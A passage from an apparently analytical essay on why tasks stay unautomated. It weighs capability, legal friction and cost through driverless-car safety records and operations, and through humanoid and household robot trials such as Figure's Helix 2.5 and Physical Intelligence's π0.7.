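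People also make many mistakes at work. In METR's first study, they succeeded on only about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. But their success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer than a constant hazard (a fixed chance of failure per minute) would predict. At 12 hours it was still above 20 percent, while a constant hazard would give about 0.4 percent. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, though he noted that averaging over people of different skill could also produce this pattern.

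Noticing one's own mistakes and recognising when to ask for help are both abilities, and an AI system could have them. A clerk who miscopies a number, sees that the total looks wrong and corrects it has a skill that the insurer's software lacks, even if both enter the same share of numbers correctly at the first attempt. So when a firm has to check everything because its machine can't pick out its own doubtful cases, the cost of checking is a sign of missing capability. The weak results on discrimination suggest that this is common.

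Responsibility comes from the contracts and laws that allow a careless worker to be sacked or sued, not from the worker's abilities. A company can take on responsibility for a machine, as the maker of IDx-DR did. Responsibility does affect performance, because someone who could lose a licence has a reason to take care. But if an employer rejects a machine solely because nobody will accept liability for it, that does not show that the machine works badly.

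The need to prove that a machine is safe doesn't fit neatly as either a limit of capability or a cost of use. A car might be ten times safer than a human driver when it leaves the factory, but its maker might need years to establish this. That delay is a cost of use, because the car already has the ability and lacks only the evidence. The delay would shrink as the miles accumulated, even if the car never improved.

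One way to separate the explanations is to imagine that checking were instant, free and perfect. A machine with an independent 50 percent chance of success on each attempt could then try a task up to five times and succeed 97 percent of the time, so a firm would need some other reason to keep a person on such work. Programming comes closer to this than most office work because programmers can run automatic tests. Rabanser and colleagues also note that coding assistants spread widely despite their unreliability because a person reviews the output. But checking would not have helped with the tasks that GPT-5 failed in every run. It also wouldn't help much with driving, because a car can't retry a junction after a mistake.

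The definition of a "capable machine" also affects what the Bayes' rule calculation can establish. If it means a machine that usually gets the work right, an unautomated office is weak evidence that no such machine exists, because the cost of checking its work could easily keep people in the job. If it means a machine that a firm could safely leave alone, the same office is much stronger evidence that none exists. Even then, a machine that does 95 percent of the work correctly but needs supervision may already exist.

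## Driving: what limits driverless cars where the law allows them

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that computers could not take over. They argued that a driver turning left across oncoming traffic responds to so many things at once that it was hard to imagine anyone writing down the rules. The evidence at the time supported their view. That March the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 150 miles of desert, and the best entry got a little over seven miles.

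Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and predictions about driverless cars were soon more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. Google co-founder Sergey Brin predicted in 2012 that ordinary people would be using driverless cars within five years. Ford promised in 2016 to have cars without steering wheels carrying passengers by 2021, but it closed its driverless venture, Argo AI, in 2022. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla carried its first robotaxi passengers in 2025, with an employee in the front seat.

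*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes crashes that helped to end two other programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and GM gave up on robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. The suspension was a legal barrier, but the car had also failed to recognise that a person was underneath it.

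Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the company had between 4,000 and 4,500 cars in 15 metropolitan areas and was preparing to launch in about a dozen more. Waymo does not publish a national monthly ride count. Herger guesses 4 million in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026), but he seems to have mistaken California's total for the Bay Area's. California had about 2,150 of the 3,800 cars he lists, and Waymo gave 1.53 million rides there in September. If cars elsewhere were equally busy, the national total was about 2.7 million.

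### Who has taken the driver out

The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation in levels. At Level 2, which many carmakers sell, the car steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no human driver, but only under set conditions, such as a particular area and tolerable weather. A Level 5 car could drive in all conditions. None exists, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. A machine that could drive as generally as a competent person would be close to Level 5, though the standard is slightly lower because competent people don't drive in blizzards.

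Level 2 cars can look much more capable than they are. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. An owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to step in about once a year, and might conclude that the car can drive itself. A fleet of 4,000 driverless taxis with the same error rate, each covering 170 miles a day, would make 68 of these mistakes daily.

Tesla has both kinds of system. It sells Level 2 software to the public, and it has been removing the employees who ride along in its Robotaxis. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported in August that the Austin fleet appeared to be operating without them. According to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026), Tesla's unsupervised mileage rose from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by 3 September. That is fast growth from a small base, as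 Waymo drives a million miles in California alone in less than three days.

Like Waymo, Baidu's Apollo Go runs a large driverless service. Apollo Go, the largest Chinese operator, reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, using a car that cost less than $30,000 to make. Two other Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, also carry passengers without drivers. In Las Vegas, Uber and Motional removed the safety drivers from their robotaxis in December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*.

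Driverless trucks are further behind, although a motorway has no pedestrians and few junctions. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the seat at the truck maker's request. In December 2026 another developer, Kodiak, rated itself 99 percent ready to haul goods for IKEA on the same motorway, but said it would not start until it had finished its safety case, the formal argument that a system is safe enough to use. High speed makes mistakes more serious, and a truck that is unsure what to do can't safely stop in its lane. Waymo has had similar trouble on motorways. Even before California's ban in November, it kept its cars off them for more than two months, until late July 2026.

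### How Waymo opens a city

In a new city, Waymo first sends out human-driven cars to record the streets. It uses the recordings to build a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights, and to collect examples of how local people drive. It did this in Tokyo in 2025. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) studies how to adapt driving software to a new city without those local driving examples.

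Next, the software drives while a trained person sits ready to take over. Engineers study its mistakes and replay difficult moments in simulation. Before Waymo releases a version for driverless use, it prepares a safety case, with test results and the methods behind them, and must get any permission the state requires. Employees usually ride first, followed by selected members of the public and then anyone with the app.

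Waymo now takes much less time to go from its first public riders in a city to opening the service to everyone. In San Francisco, it began carrying members of the public without a driver in 2022 and opened the service to everyone in June 2024. In San Diego and Tampa, it began admitting people from a waiting list on 1 September 2026, and Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced on 14 October that anyone there could hail a ride. Waymo had said in November 2025 that it would start driving in Tampa with people at the wheel, so the whole process there took about 11 months.

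Snow may be harder. Denver started on the same day as San Diego and Tampa, but the October announcement did not include it. Waymo named Minneapolis and Tampa as future cities on the same day, but Minneapolis was still not on the list of served cities when Tampa opened. Snow may not have caused either delay, since Minnesota's law differs from Florida's and a company has to open its cities in some order. But Waymo's published safety comparison includes no city with appreciable snowfall, so it provides no evidence that the cars can cope with snow.

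Waymo's service also covers only part of each city. In Houston, it served about 50 square miles in September, less than a tenth of the city's land. The operating areas Herger lists for that month total roughly 1,600 square miles. In a single week in October, Waymo announced nearly 250 more across five regions (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

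### The crash record

Driverless-car crashes are hard to compare with those of human drivers because companies and drivers report different things. Until 2025, federal rules made driverless-car companies report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Human drivers often fail to report far more serious crashes, including about a third of those that injure someone.

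Teoh and colleagues read 1,692 federal records from 2021 to 2024, which covered 977 separate incidents. They excluded incidents that happened on private property, were not crashes or involved a person driving. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, and answered yes or maybe for 22 percent. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel, which had driven about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people driving in the same areas and years, not counting freeways.

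Waymo's rate was therefore 68 percent lower. It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes. Waymo supplied the mileage data, but the researchers did not work for Waymo, and they counted every uncertain case against it.

In its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or 3 instead of about 58. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals. Those for Waymo's figures are based on its crash counts and assume that the human rates are exactly right.

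| Comparison | Type of crash | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | Any that a person would report | 68% | 60–75% |
| Teoh and colleagues | With an injury | 81% | 68–89% |
| Waymo | With an injury | 82% | 79–85% |
| Waymo | With a serious injury or death | 95% | 85–99% |

Insurance data also suggest that driverless cars are safer than human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo that covered 25.3 million miles. Injury claims were 92 percent lower than for human drivers in general and 90 percent lower than for people driving the newest cars, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference.

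Levy and Murnane's left turn now looks like an especially unlucky example. Waymo counts 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, and estimates that human drivers would have had 404. Its smallest improvement is in rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an estimated 169 for human drivers. In most of the rear-end crashes in Teoh and colleagues' data, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

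Some of the difference in injuries arises because nearly half the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. If the crashes of empty cars had caused injuries as often as those of occupied ones, the 81 percent reduction would have been about 74 percent. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the cars' advantage over sober, attentive drivers is probably smaller. That advantage is difficult to measure because nobody knows how many miles those drivers travel. Deaths are so rare that comparing them separately would require many more miles of driving.

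These doubts are too small to overturn the finding that Waymo crashes much less than people do on the city streets it serves. Its advantage has held up as the service has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80 percent reduction in injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, close to the 82 percent reduction over a distance 38 times as long. If the software had merely learned a few familiar streets, its record should have worsened as it reached new ones.

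### Failures that crash counts miss

A car can drive badly without hitting anything. US law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for one and then drove past it, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six.

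Waymo said it had corrected the software in every affected car by 17 November 2025, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, says that most of the incidents it identified happened after that date. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate. Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Both statements could be true if the first correction failed and later ones worked. Waymo still needed several months and at least one failed attempt to get its cars to follow a rule that a learner driver needs to hear only once.

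Emergencies are another weak point. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* reports that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and that such events rarely appear in the federal crash data. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark. Waymo explained that the cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but sometimes requested confirmation from a remote employee, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came too slowly. Human drivers would not have had this delay, because they don't rely on a shared group of remote employees.

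In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway-safety offices, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. His complaint is fair for city streets, where banning Waymo would probably lead to more injuries. It is a weaker objection to California's freeway ban, because every comparison in the table excludes freeways, and a good record on city streets is little evidence of how the cars handle roadworks at 65 miles an hour.

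### What happens where the law permits driverless cars

The state of the technology, rather than the law, can explain why driverless taxis were slow to reach Texas. In 2017, Texas passed a law that permitted cars without drivers throughout the state and stopped its cities from banning them. Waymo began limited driverless operation in Austin seven years later, in 2024. The delay occurred even though Texas has large, mostly snowless cities with wide roads, and several well-funded companies wanted to enter the market.

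California is an example of the opposite. A company there needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to operate the cars and another from the state's utilities commission to charge passengers. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* that the commission approved Waymo's expansion to San Diego in mid-August 2026. Waymo began admitting riders there about two weeks later. It can't have developed the ability to drive in San Diego in that time, so it had evidently been ready, or nearly ready, and waiting for approval.

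The same approval covered 18 counties, but in most of them Waymo served far less of the area than it was allowed to. According to Hubbard, the number of census tracts in Waymo's filings rose from 1,796 to 6,298, but this is the area Waymo reports on, not the area where people can get a ride. Waymo said it would expand gradually. The law was thus the immediate obstacle in San Diego, but something else still prevents service in much of the rest of the approved area.

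When Waymo obtained permission to test in New York City in 2025, state law still required a person at the wheel. The absence of driverless taxis there was therefore almost no evidence about whether the cars could handle Manhattan. Even if the state repealed the law, Waymo would still have to validate its software on the city's streets and in its winters before offering a driverless service.

Legal permission can also be narrower than it appears. Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021, but in October 2026 Waymo was still only planning to enter the country. Each vehicle type and operating area there needs official approval, so a foreign company may reasonably prefer to expand across Florida first.

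### Remote assistance

When a driverless car can't decide what to do, it can ask for remote assistance from a person. At Waymo, that person typically answers a question or suggests a path, and the car does the driving. Tesla's staff sometimes do the driving themselves. In a CNBC report listed by AIAIAI.FYI, Musk says that Tesla's Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, get stuck and that staff drive them remotely.

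Hubbard reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops by Waymo's cars in California in the third quarter of 2026. That is about one every 200 miles, or four for every 100 rides. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so there is no sign yet that the cars need help less often.

The stops still require little labour. If each took three minutes, they would add up to about 8,000 hours, whereas human drivers averaging 15 miles an hour would have needed 2.2 million hours to cover the same 33.3 million miles. Actual staffing is higher than the stops alone would require, because assistants also have to be on duty when they aren't needed. Waymo told a US senator in early 2026 that about 70 assistants were working at any one time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars, which is one for more than 40 cars.

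Waymo's cars still cannot get out of an unfamiliar situation without help, as a competent driver can, but their use of remote assistance does not mean that the company has secretly kept its drivers. Waymo can provide this help cheaply as long as difficult situations arise one at a time. During the San Francisco power cut, they arose at the same time.

### Cars, fares and empty miles

A robotaxi has to be busy to cover its fixed costs. In September, Waymo's California cars each gave roughly 24 rides a day. If a car with its sensors costs $150,000 and lasts five years, it costs $82 a day before cleaning, charging, repairs and insurance, or $3.40 a ride at 24 rides a day. In a small town with only six rides a day, the same car would cost nearly $14 a ride. A $30,000 car would cost about $2.70 a ride even there, so cheaper vehicles would make robotaxis viable in many more places.

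A human driver who earns $20 an hour and gives two rides an hour costs $10 a ride, so in a busy city replacing the driver would save more than even an expensive car costs. Passengers have also been willing to pay extra. In spring 2025, the price-comparison company Obi found that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. At those prices, Waymo competes on comfort or novelty and cannot yet compete on price.

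None of this shows that Waymo makes money on each ride, and its division's losses don't settle the question, because they include research, expansion and other companies. But Waymo has enough capital to grow. According to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, it plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. At $150,000 each, 16,000 more cars would cost $2.4 billion, a small part of the $21 billion it raised this year.

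Waymo's cars will need passengers, however. In the third quarter, their mileage in California rose by 18 percent while rides fell by 3 percent. The share of miles driven without a passenger rose from 41.1 to 47.9 percent. The cars therefore drove 1.92 miles for each passenger mile, up from 1.70, which raised the cost of energy, wear and remote assistance per passenger mile by about 13 percent.

Empty miles are a normal part of taxi work. California's air regulator estimated that in 2018, cars working for Uber, Lyft and similar companies drove 38.5 percent of their miles without a passenger. Waymo's share was close to that in the second quarter. Hubbard suggests that the later increase could come from a fleet that grew faster than demand, from cars preparing to serve new areas, or from the interruption to freeway service. The first explanation would support the cost view, because Waymo would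 have had more working cars than it could fill. The second would be temporary. September's record ridership suggests that demand is still growing, but it was only about 8 percent above the weekly peak in April.

### How much of the gap each view explains

Driverless cars still do a tiny share of American driving. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 in the areas for which it publishes figures. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so this was roughly one in every 16,000 miles driven in those six months.

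Taxis could never account for most of the gap between today's cars and a general machine version of driving, because most people drive their own cars. Nobody sells a private car that can take its sleeping owner anywhere, though it would have an enormous market, including in Texas, and would not depend on a steady supply of passengers. Waymo's difficulties with freeways, snow and unusual events suggest why, as does its need to validate each new area before it removes the driver. The capability view therefore explains most of the gap.

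Having to prove that the cars are safe lengthens the delay. Tampa opened quickly, which suggests that Waymo's cars could already drive safely in many places where the company has not yet shown that they can.

The friction view explains much less of the national gap, but it explains a lot in some places. A law can keep robotaxis out of a city as large as New York, and waiting for a permit can delay a service that is otherwise ready, as in San Diego. The cost view best explains the lack of robotaxis in small towns and on quiet suburban streets, where even a robotaxi that drove perfectly would often have no passenger. It also helps explain why growth in California has slowed.

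Driving gives mixed support to the inference that machines can't do a task because it hasn't been automated. In 2018, Arizona and Texas allowed driverless cars and companies were spending billions on them, but nobody was yet running a driverless taxi service open to everyone. Someone who concluded from this that no car was good enough would have been right. Levy and Murnane went further and argued that because no machine could drive, none was likely to, and on city streets they were wrong within two decades.

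The absence of a driverless taxi service is now much less reliable evidence that the cars cannot drive on a city's ordinary streets, because service can lag behind ability. In August 2026 a resident of Tampa could not hail a driverless taxi, but by the middle of October anyone in the city could order one.

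## Physical work: whether robots cope with places and objects new to them

Small errors matter far more for a robot that has to handle objects, such as one clearing a kitchen, than for a driverless car, which has to avoid touching anything. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI published in February, Rivière and Denain (2026) point out that a robot crossing a room can be 10 centimetres off course without causing trouble, but one reaching for a glass cannot. They found self-guiding machines in commercial use in warehouses, in mines and under the sea, while most robots that handle objects were still in the laboratory.

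### Industrial robots and humanoids

Factories worldwide now have more than five million industrial robots, a record, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype faces reality* (2026). Most do narrow tasks, such as welding the same joint on thousands of car frames or moving vials between two fixed points in a pharmaceutical plant. Engineers program the motion and make sure every frame or vial arrives in the same position, so the robot doesn't have to recognise anything.

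A few robots handle a wide range of objects as long as the place stays the same. Amazon's Vulcan, a robotic arm, takes books, bottles and bags of sweets out of storage pods at close to human speed, and calls a person when it can't manage an item. Rivière and Denain estimate from interviews with roboticists that such warehouse robots are more than 99 percent reliable. But Vulcan can hardly move from its spot and works in an area closed to people.

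Sales of humanoid robots have grown quickly, but most buyers don't use them for ordinary work. Manufacturers shipped about 15,000 in 2025, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling to Enter* (2026) cites a count of more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026. About a third of these were for entertainment, and 27 percent were for research or for producing training data. Only 12.8 percent were for manufacturing and 4.9 percent for logistics, about 3,900 robots in total.

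Even those 3,900 may not be replacing workers. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, has been trying its humanoids in car factories since 2024. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, says they do only simple assembly, work less efficiently than people and need retraining for each new task.

Weak bodies only partly explain why robots struggle with new places and objects. In August 2026 a humanoid robot called Tiangong ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58. Running is as ancient a skill as grasping, so Moravec's paradox alone doesn't explain why robots mastered running so much earlier. A more likely reason is that robots can easily practise balance in simulation, while simulating how a duvet bunches up under a hand is much harder. The Californian humanoid robot company Figure trained its robots' balance in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once, according to its *Introducing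 Helix 02*.

### Eleven months in a car plant

Figure's longest factory job was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where its Figure 02 humanoid placed sheet-metal parts on a fixture for other machines to weld. Sacra's *Figure AI* reports daily 10-hour shifts over 11 months, with more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts loaded, or about 72 an hour. Those hours amount to about 125 full shifts in a period with about 240 weekdays, so the robot ran for roughly half the time that daily shifts would require.

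Figure aimed for no human interventions in a shift, but the totals do not include how many there were. The forearm failed more often than any other part. The robot moved the same parts to the same place, which is close to what industrial arms already do. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that a humanoid can keep working for months, but very weak evidence that it could cope with a different factory.

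Dyna Robotics, which makes folding robots for laundries, has given more detail about human intervention. Rivière and Denain report that one of its robots folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help. It succeeded 99.4 percent of the time, at about 60 percent of human speed. In a commercial laundry, Dyna's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for 10 clients in three months, and 99 percent passed the quality check. This was paid work, but the robots handled simple, uniform pieces of cloth rather than a family's mixed laundry.

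### How a model turns pictures into movement

To make robots cope with more variety, developers mostly use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe one that the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. In its fullest form, it works like this:

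1. A person gives an instruction, such as "clean the kitchen". A language model chooses the next small step, such as opening the fridge door.
2. An image generator draws what the cameras should see once the robot has finished that step, including how the gripper holds the handle.
3. The main model receives the step, the drawing, pictures from up to four cameras and the current positions of the robot's joints.
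4. A part of the model called the action expert produces the next 50 movement commands, which cover one second on most of the company's robots. It begins with random numbers and refines them into a usable motion in five passes.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands. By then the model has new pictures and predicts again.

Physical Intelligence trains the model mainly on recordings of robots at work. Let a stand for the movements in a recording, o for the images and joint positions that came before them, and C for the instruction and other context. Training adjusts the model's roughly five billion numbers to raise the average of

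log π(a | o, C),

where π is the probability that the model gives to the recorded movements. Many of the recordings show failures or clumsy attempts, which would normally teach the robot to be clumsy. The company therefore labels them for quality, speed and mistakes, and includes these labels in C. When the robot is working, C asks for top quality and no mistakes.

Figure's *Helix* describes a different division of work, in which one model slowly interprets the scene and the request and another issues commands 200 times a second. The next version, Helix 02, also reads touch sensors in the robot's fingertips, whereas π0.7 relies on pictures and joint positions.

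A vision-language-action model is usually built on a model already trained on web images and text, so it can recognise a fridge before it is trained on any robot recordings. But the web has almost no records of motor commands, touch or force. Figure's *Project Go-Big* notes that there is no "YouTube for robot behaviors". An ordinary video of someone opening a jar shows where the fingers go but not how hard they grip. Companies can get complete recordings by having people steer robots remotely, but this yields at most an hour of data for each hour of paid work on each robot.

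### Helix 2.5 in thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure has tried to get round the shortage by recording people instead of robots. Its collection of human behaviour, called Index, grows by about 35 minutes every second, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article by the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology (腾讯科技). Matching that rate would take about 2,100 people recording day and night.

In September 2026 Figure tested whether these recordings helped its robots in places they had never been. The company rented 30 homes in the Bay Area, according to its chief executive, Adcock (2026). It collected no data in the homes and did not adapt the software to them. Its humanoid robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold towels and put them away, and make a bed. AI software and human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the training data for these chores.

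A robot that left one toy on the floor got no credit, and a trial failed if a person intervened even once for safety. For comparison, Figure ran a second model with the same design and chore-specific training, but without Index.

The new model, Helix 2.5, completed 237 of 420 trials (56 percent), while the comparison model completed 9 percent. The evaluation was blind, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). But Figure designed the test, picked the chores and announced the result, so it could have chosen chores that suited its robot. Such a choice would affect the 56 percent more than the difference between the models, because both faced the same chores under the same conditions.

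Figure had already trained the robot on all three chores in other places. It also made a separate version of the model for each chore, as PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) explains. People at other companies objected that the model cannot generalise at all, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). That objection goes too far, because a robot that had only memorised its training rooms could hardly make beds in unfamiliar ones. But the test did not include any other chores, such as wiping a table or emptying a bin, so it provides no evidence that the robot could do them.

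Strict scoring also makes the robot look worse at single movements than it is. Suppose it had to put away 14 toys and completed the whole job 56 percent of the time. If each toy carried the same independent risk, the chance of putting any one toy away would be

0.56^(1/14) ≈ 0.96.

A robot that handles 96 percent of toys correctly is quite skilled, but a household wants every chore done. If the robot did each of the three chores correctly 56 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would get all three right on only about 18 percent of days.

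### π0.7 and tasks it had not practised

Physical Intelligence also tested π0.7 on tasks for which it had deliberately collected no data. The best-known was cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. When told only to load the potato, the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026). The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM like generalization flaws included* describes this attempt as a failure. The robot did much better when a person talked it through each step, such as opening the fryer and picking up the potato.

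The company then used several of these coached attempts to train the part of the system that chooses the next step. Afterwards, the robot could do the task alone about as well as with a coach, although nobody had steered its arms through the task. So it already had most of the movements it needed and mainly had to learn their order.

When the researchers searched their data, they found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related material in a public collection. They concede that with so much data it is hard to know which tasks are really new. This matters less to a buyer than to a scientist, because a robot that reliably recombines old skills would be useful either way. But an adult who had only seen someone close an air fryer could load one without coaching, so π0.7 still generalises less well than people do.

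The table compares results from robots in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The tasks and pass marks differ, so small gaps between rows mean nothing.

| Task | What was new to the robot | Success rate | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking goods in warehouses | Some of the objects | Over 99% | Roboticists, in interviews |
| Folding napkins (Dyna) | Little or nothing | 99.4% | Dyna |
| Tasks in π0.7's training data | Little or nothing | Often over 90% | Physical Intelligence |
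| Tasks absent from π0.7's training, or new on that robot | The task, or its pairing with the robot | 60–80% | Physical Intelligence |
| Tidying, towels and beds (Helix 2.5) | The home and the objects | 56% | Figure |

In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began letting outside developers use its models on their own robots. The company invites them to upload their own data and retrain the models on it, whereas a firm that hires a human cleaner doesn't have to provide such data.

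### Whether more data will be enough

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, says in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* that once a model starts to remix what it has learned, its abilities go up "more than linearly with the amount of data". Results from Helix 2.5 support his optimism about data. The model trained with recordings of people succeeded 56 percent of the time, while an otherwise identical model trained without them succeeded 9 percent of the time.

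The π0.7 experiments suggest that the kind of data also matters. When Ai and colleagues removed the fifth of their robot data with the most varied tasks, the model became much worse at simple new tasks. Removing a random fifth did far less damage. In another experiment, adding lower-quality recordings of laundry folding could make the model worse if the recordings had no quality labels, but improved it if they were labelled.

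Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doubts that data will solve the problem. According to *Media Monitor*, he said at Davos in January 2026 that no humanoid company has any idea how to make its robots smart enough to be useful. He argues that methods that succeeded with language do not work for robots. He wants machines to learn how the world responds to actions and use this knowledge to plan, and he has founded a company to develop the idea. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, whose own humanoids move bins in warehouses, calls the case for more data "fundamentally flawed". He expects it to be 10 years before robots do useful work in homes.

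The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that recordings without touch data cannot teach a robot skills that depend on touch, however many recordings there are. He notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors.

Helix 2.5's improvement is hard to reconcile with LeCun's view that the methods behind language models don't work for robots. It conflicts less with Brooks's view, because a robot can handle toys, towels and pillows even with a clumsy grip. A robot that learned from ordinary video to thread a needle or loosen a stiff jar lid in a kitchen it had never seen would be better evidence against Brooks's view.

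Levine could also be right about the direction of progress but wrong about how soon robots become dependable. Figure reports that success rises predictably with the amount of human data, but the usefulness of this depends on how fast it rises. To go from 56 to 99 percent success, Helix 2.5 would have to cut its failure rate from 44 percent to 1 percent. If each tenfold increase in data halved the failure rate, the model would need almost 300,000 times as much data, and Figure would have to find a better method. If each tenfold increase cut the failure rate by nine tenths, the model would need only 44 times as much.

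### What people can do with the same robots

In his December 2025 essay, Patel argued that robotics is mainly a problem of algorithms, because a person with very little training can do useful work by operating today's robots remotely. If a robot's body works well under human control, what the robot lacks on its own must be something the person supplies.

Some robots fit this argument very well. 1X sells a home humanoid called Neo for $20,000, but *Media Monitor* reports that it still needs a remote operator for most tasks, so its body can evidently do more than its software can direct. The same is true whenever a company steers a robot through a task to collect training data and the robot then fails to repeat the task alone.

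Physical Intelligence tested its π0.7 model on folding shirts with a pair of industrial arms. The company had collected most of its laundry-folding data on small, light robots and none on these much heavier arms. It gave the same task to 10 of its most experienced remote operators, who had also never folded a shirt with the arms. The operators succeeded 80.6 percent of the time and π0.7 succeeded 80 percent.

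This result fits Patel's argument less well. The operators had an average of 375 hours of practice, much more than very little training, and the software already matched them on this task. Both failed about one attempt in five at a job that most adults can do nearly every time with their own hands, so the arms, grippers and controls must explain much of the remaining failure. The operators would probably have improved with more practice, but the model might have improved too.

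Remote operation is good evidence about whether a robot's body or its software is the weak point, but much weaker evidence about whether the software needs a better algorithm or more training data. An operator brings decades of experience with cloth, doors and crockery, which is a kind of training data. Patel could be right that a better algorithm would need less experience, but Levine could reply that the model hasn't had as much as the operator.

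This also bears on Brooks's argument about touch. Many remote operators see what the robot sees but feel little or nothing through the controls. If they can still fold a shirt, the task does not require a sense of touch, at least for someone who already knows how cloth behaves.

If remotely operated robots could clean hotel rooms well, a hotel in California could hire operators in countries where pay is far lower, and immigration law would not stop it. Workers in the Philippines do help shelf-stocking robots in Japanese convenience stores when the robots get stuck, but remote cleaning has not become a large industry. This may be because current robots are too slow or fragile even with a person in control, which would make the gap in hardware larger than Patel suggests.

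### Speed, price and safety

Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people. Helix 2.5 needed more than five minutes to fold four towels in one of Figure's videos, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). Such slowness would be unacceptable on most assembly lines, but it matters much less in a house whose owner is out at work. A robot can also work longer hours than a person. One that takes four times as long but runs 20 hours a day does five hours' worth of human work.

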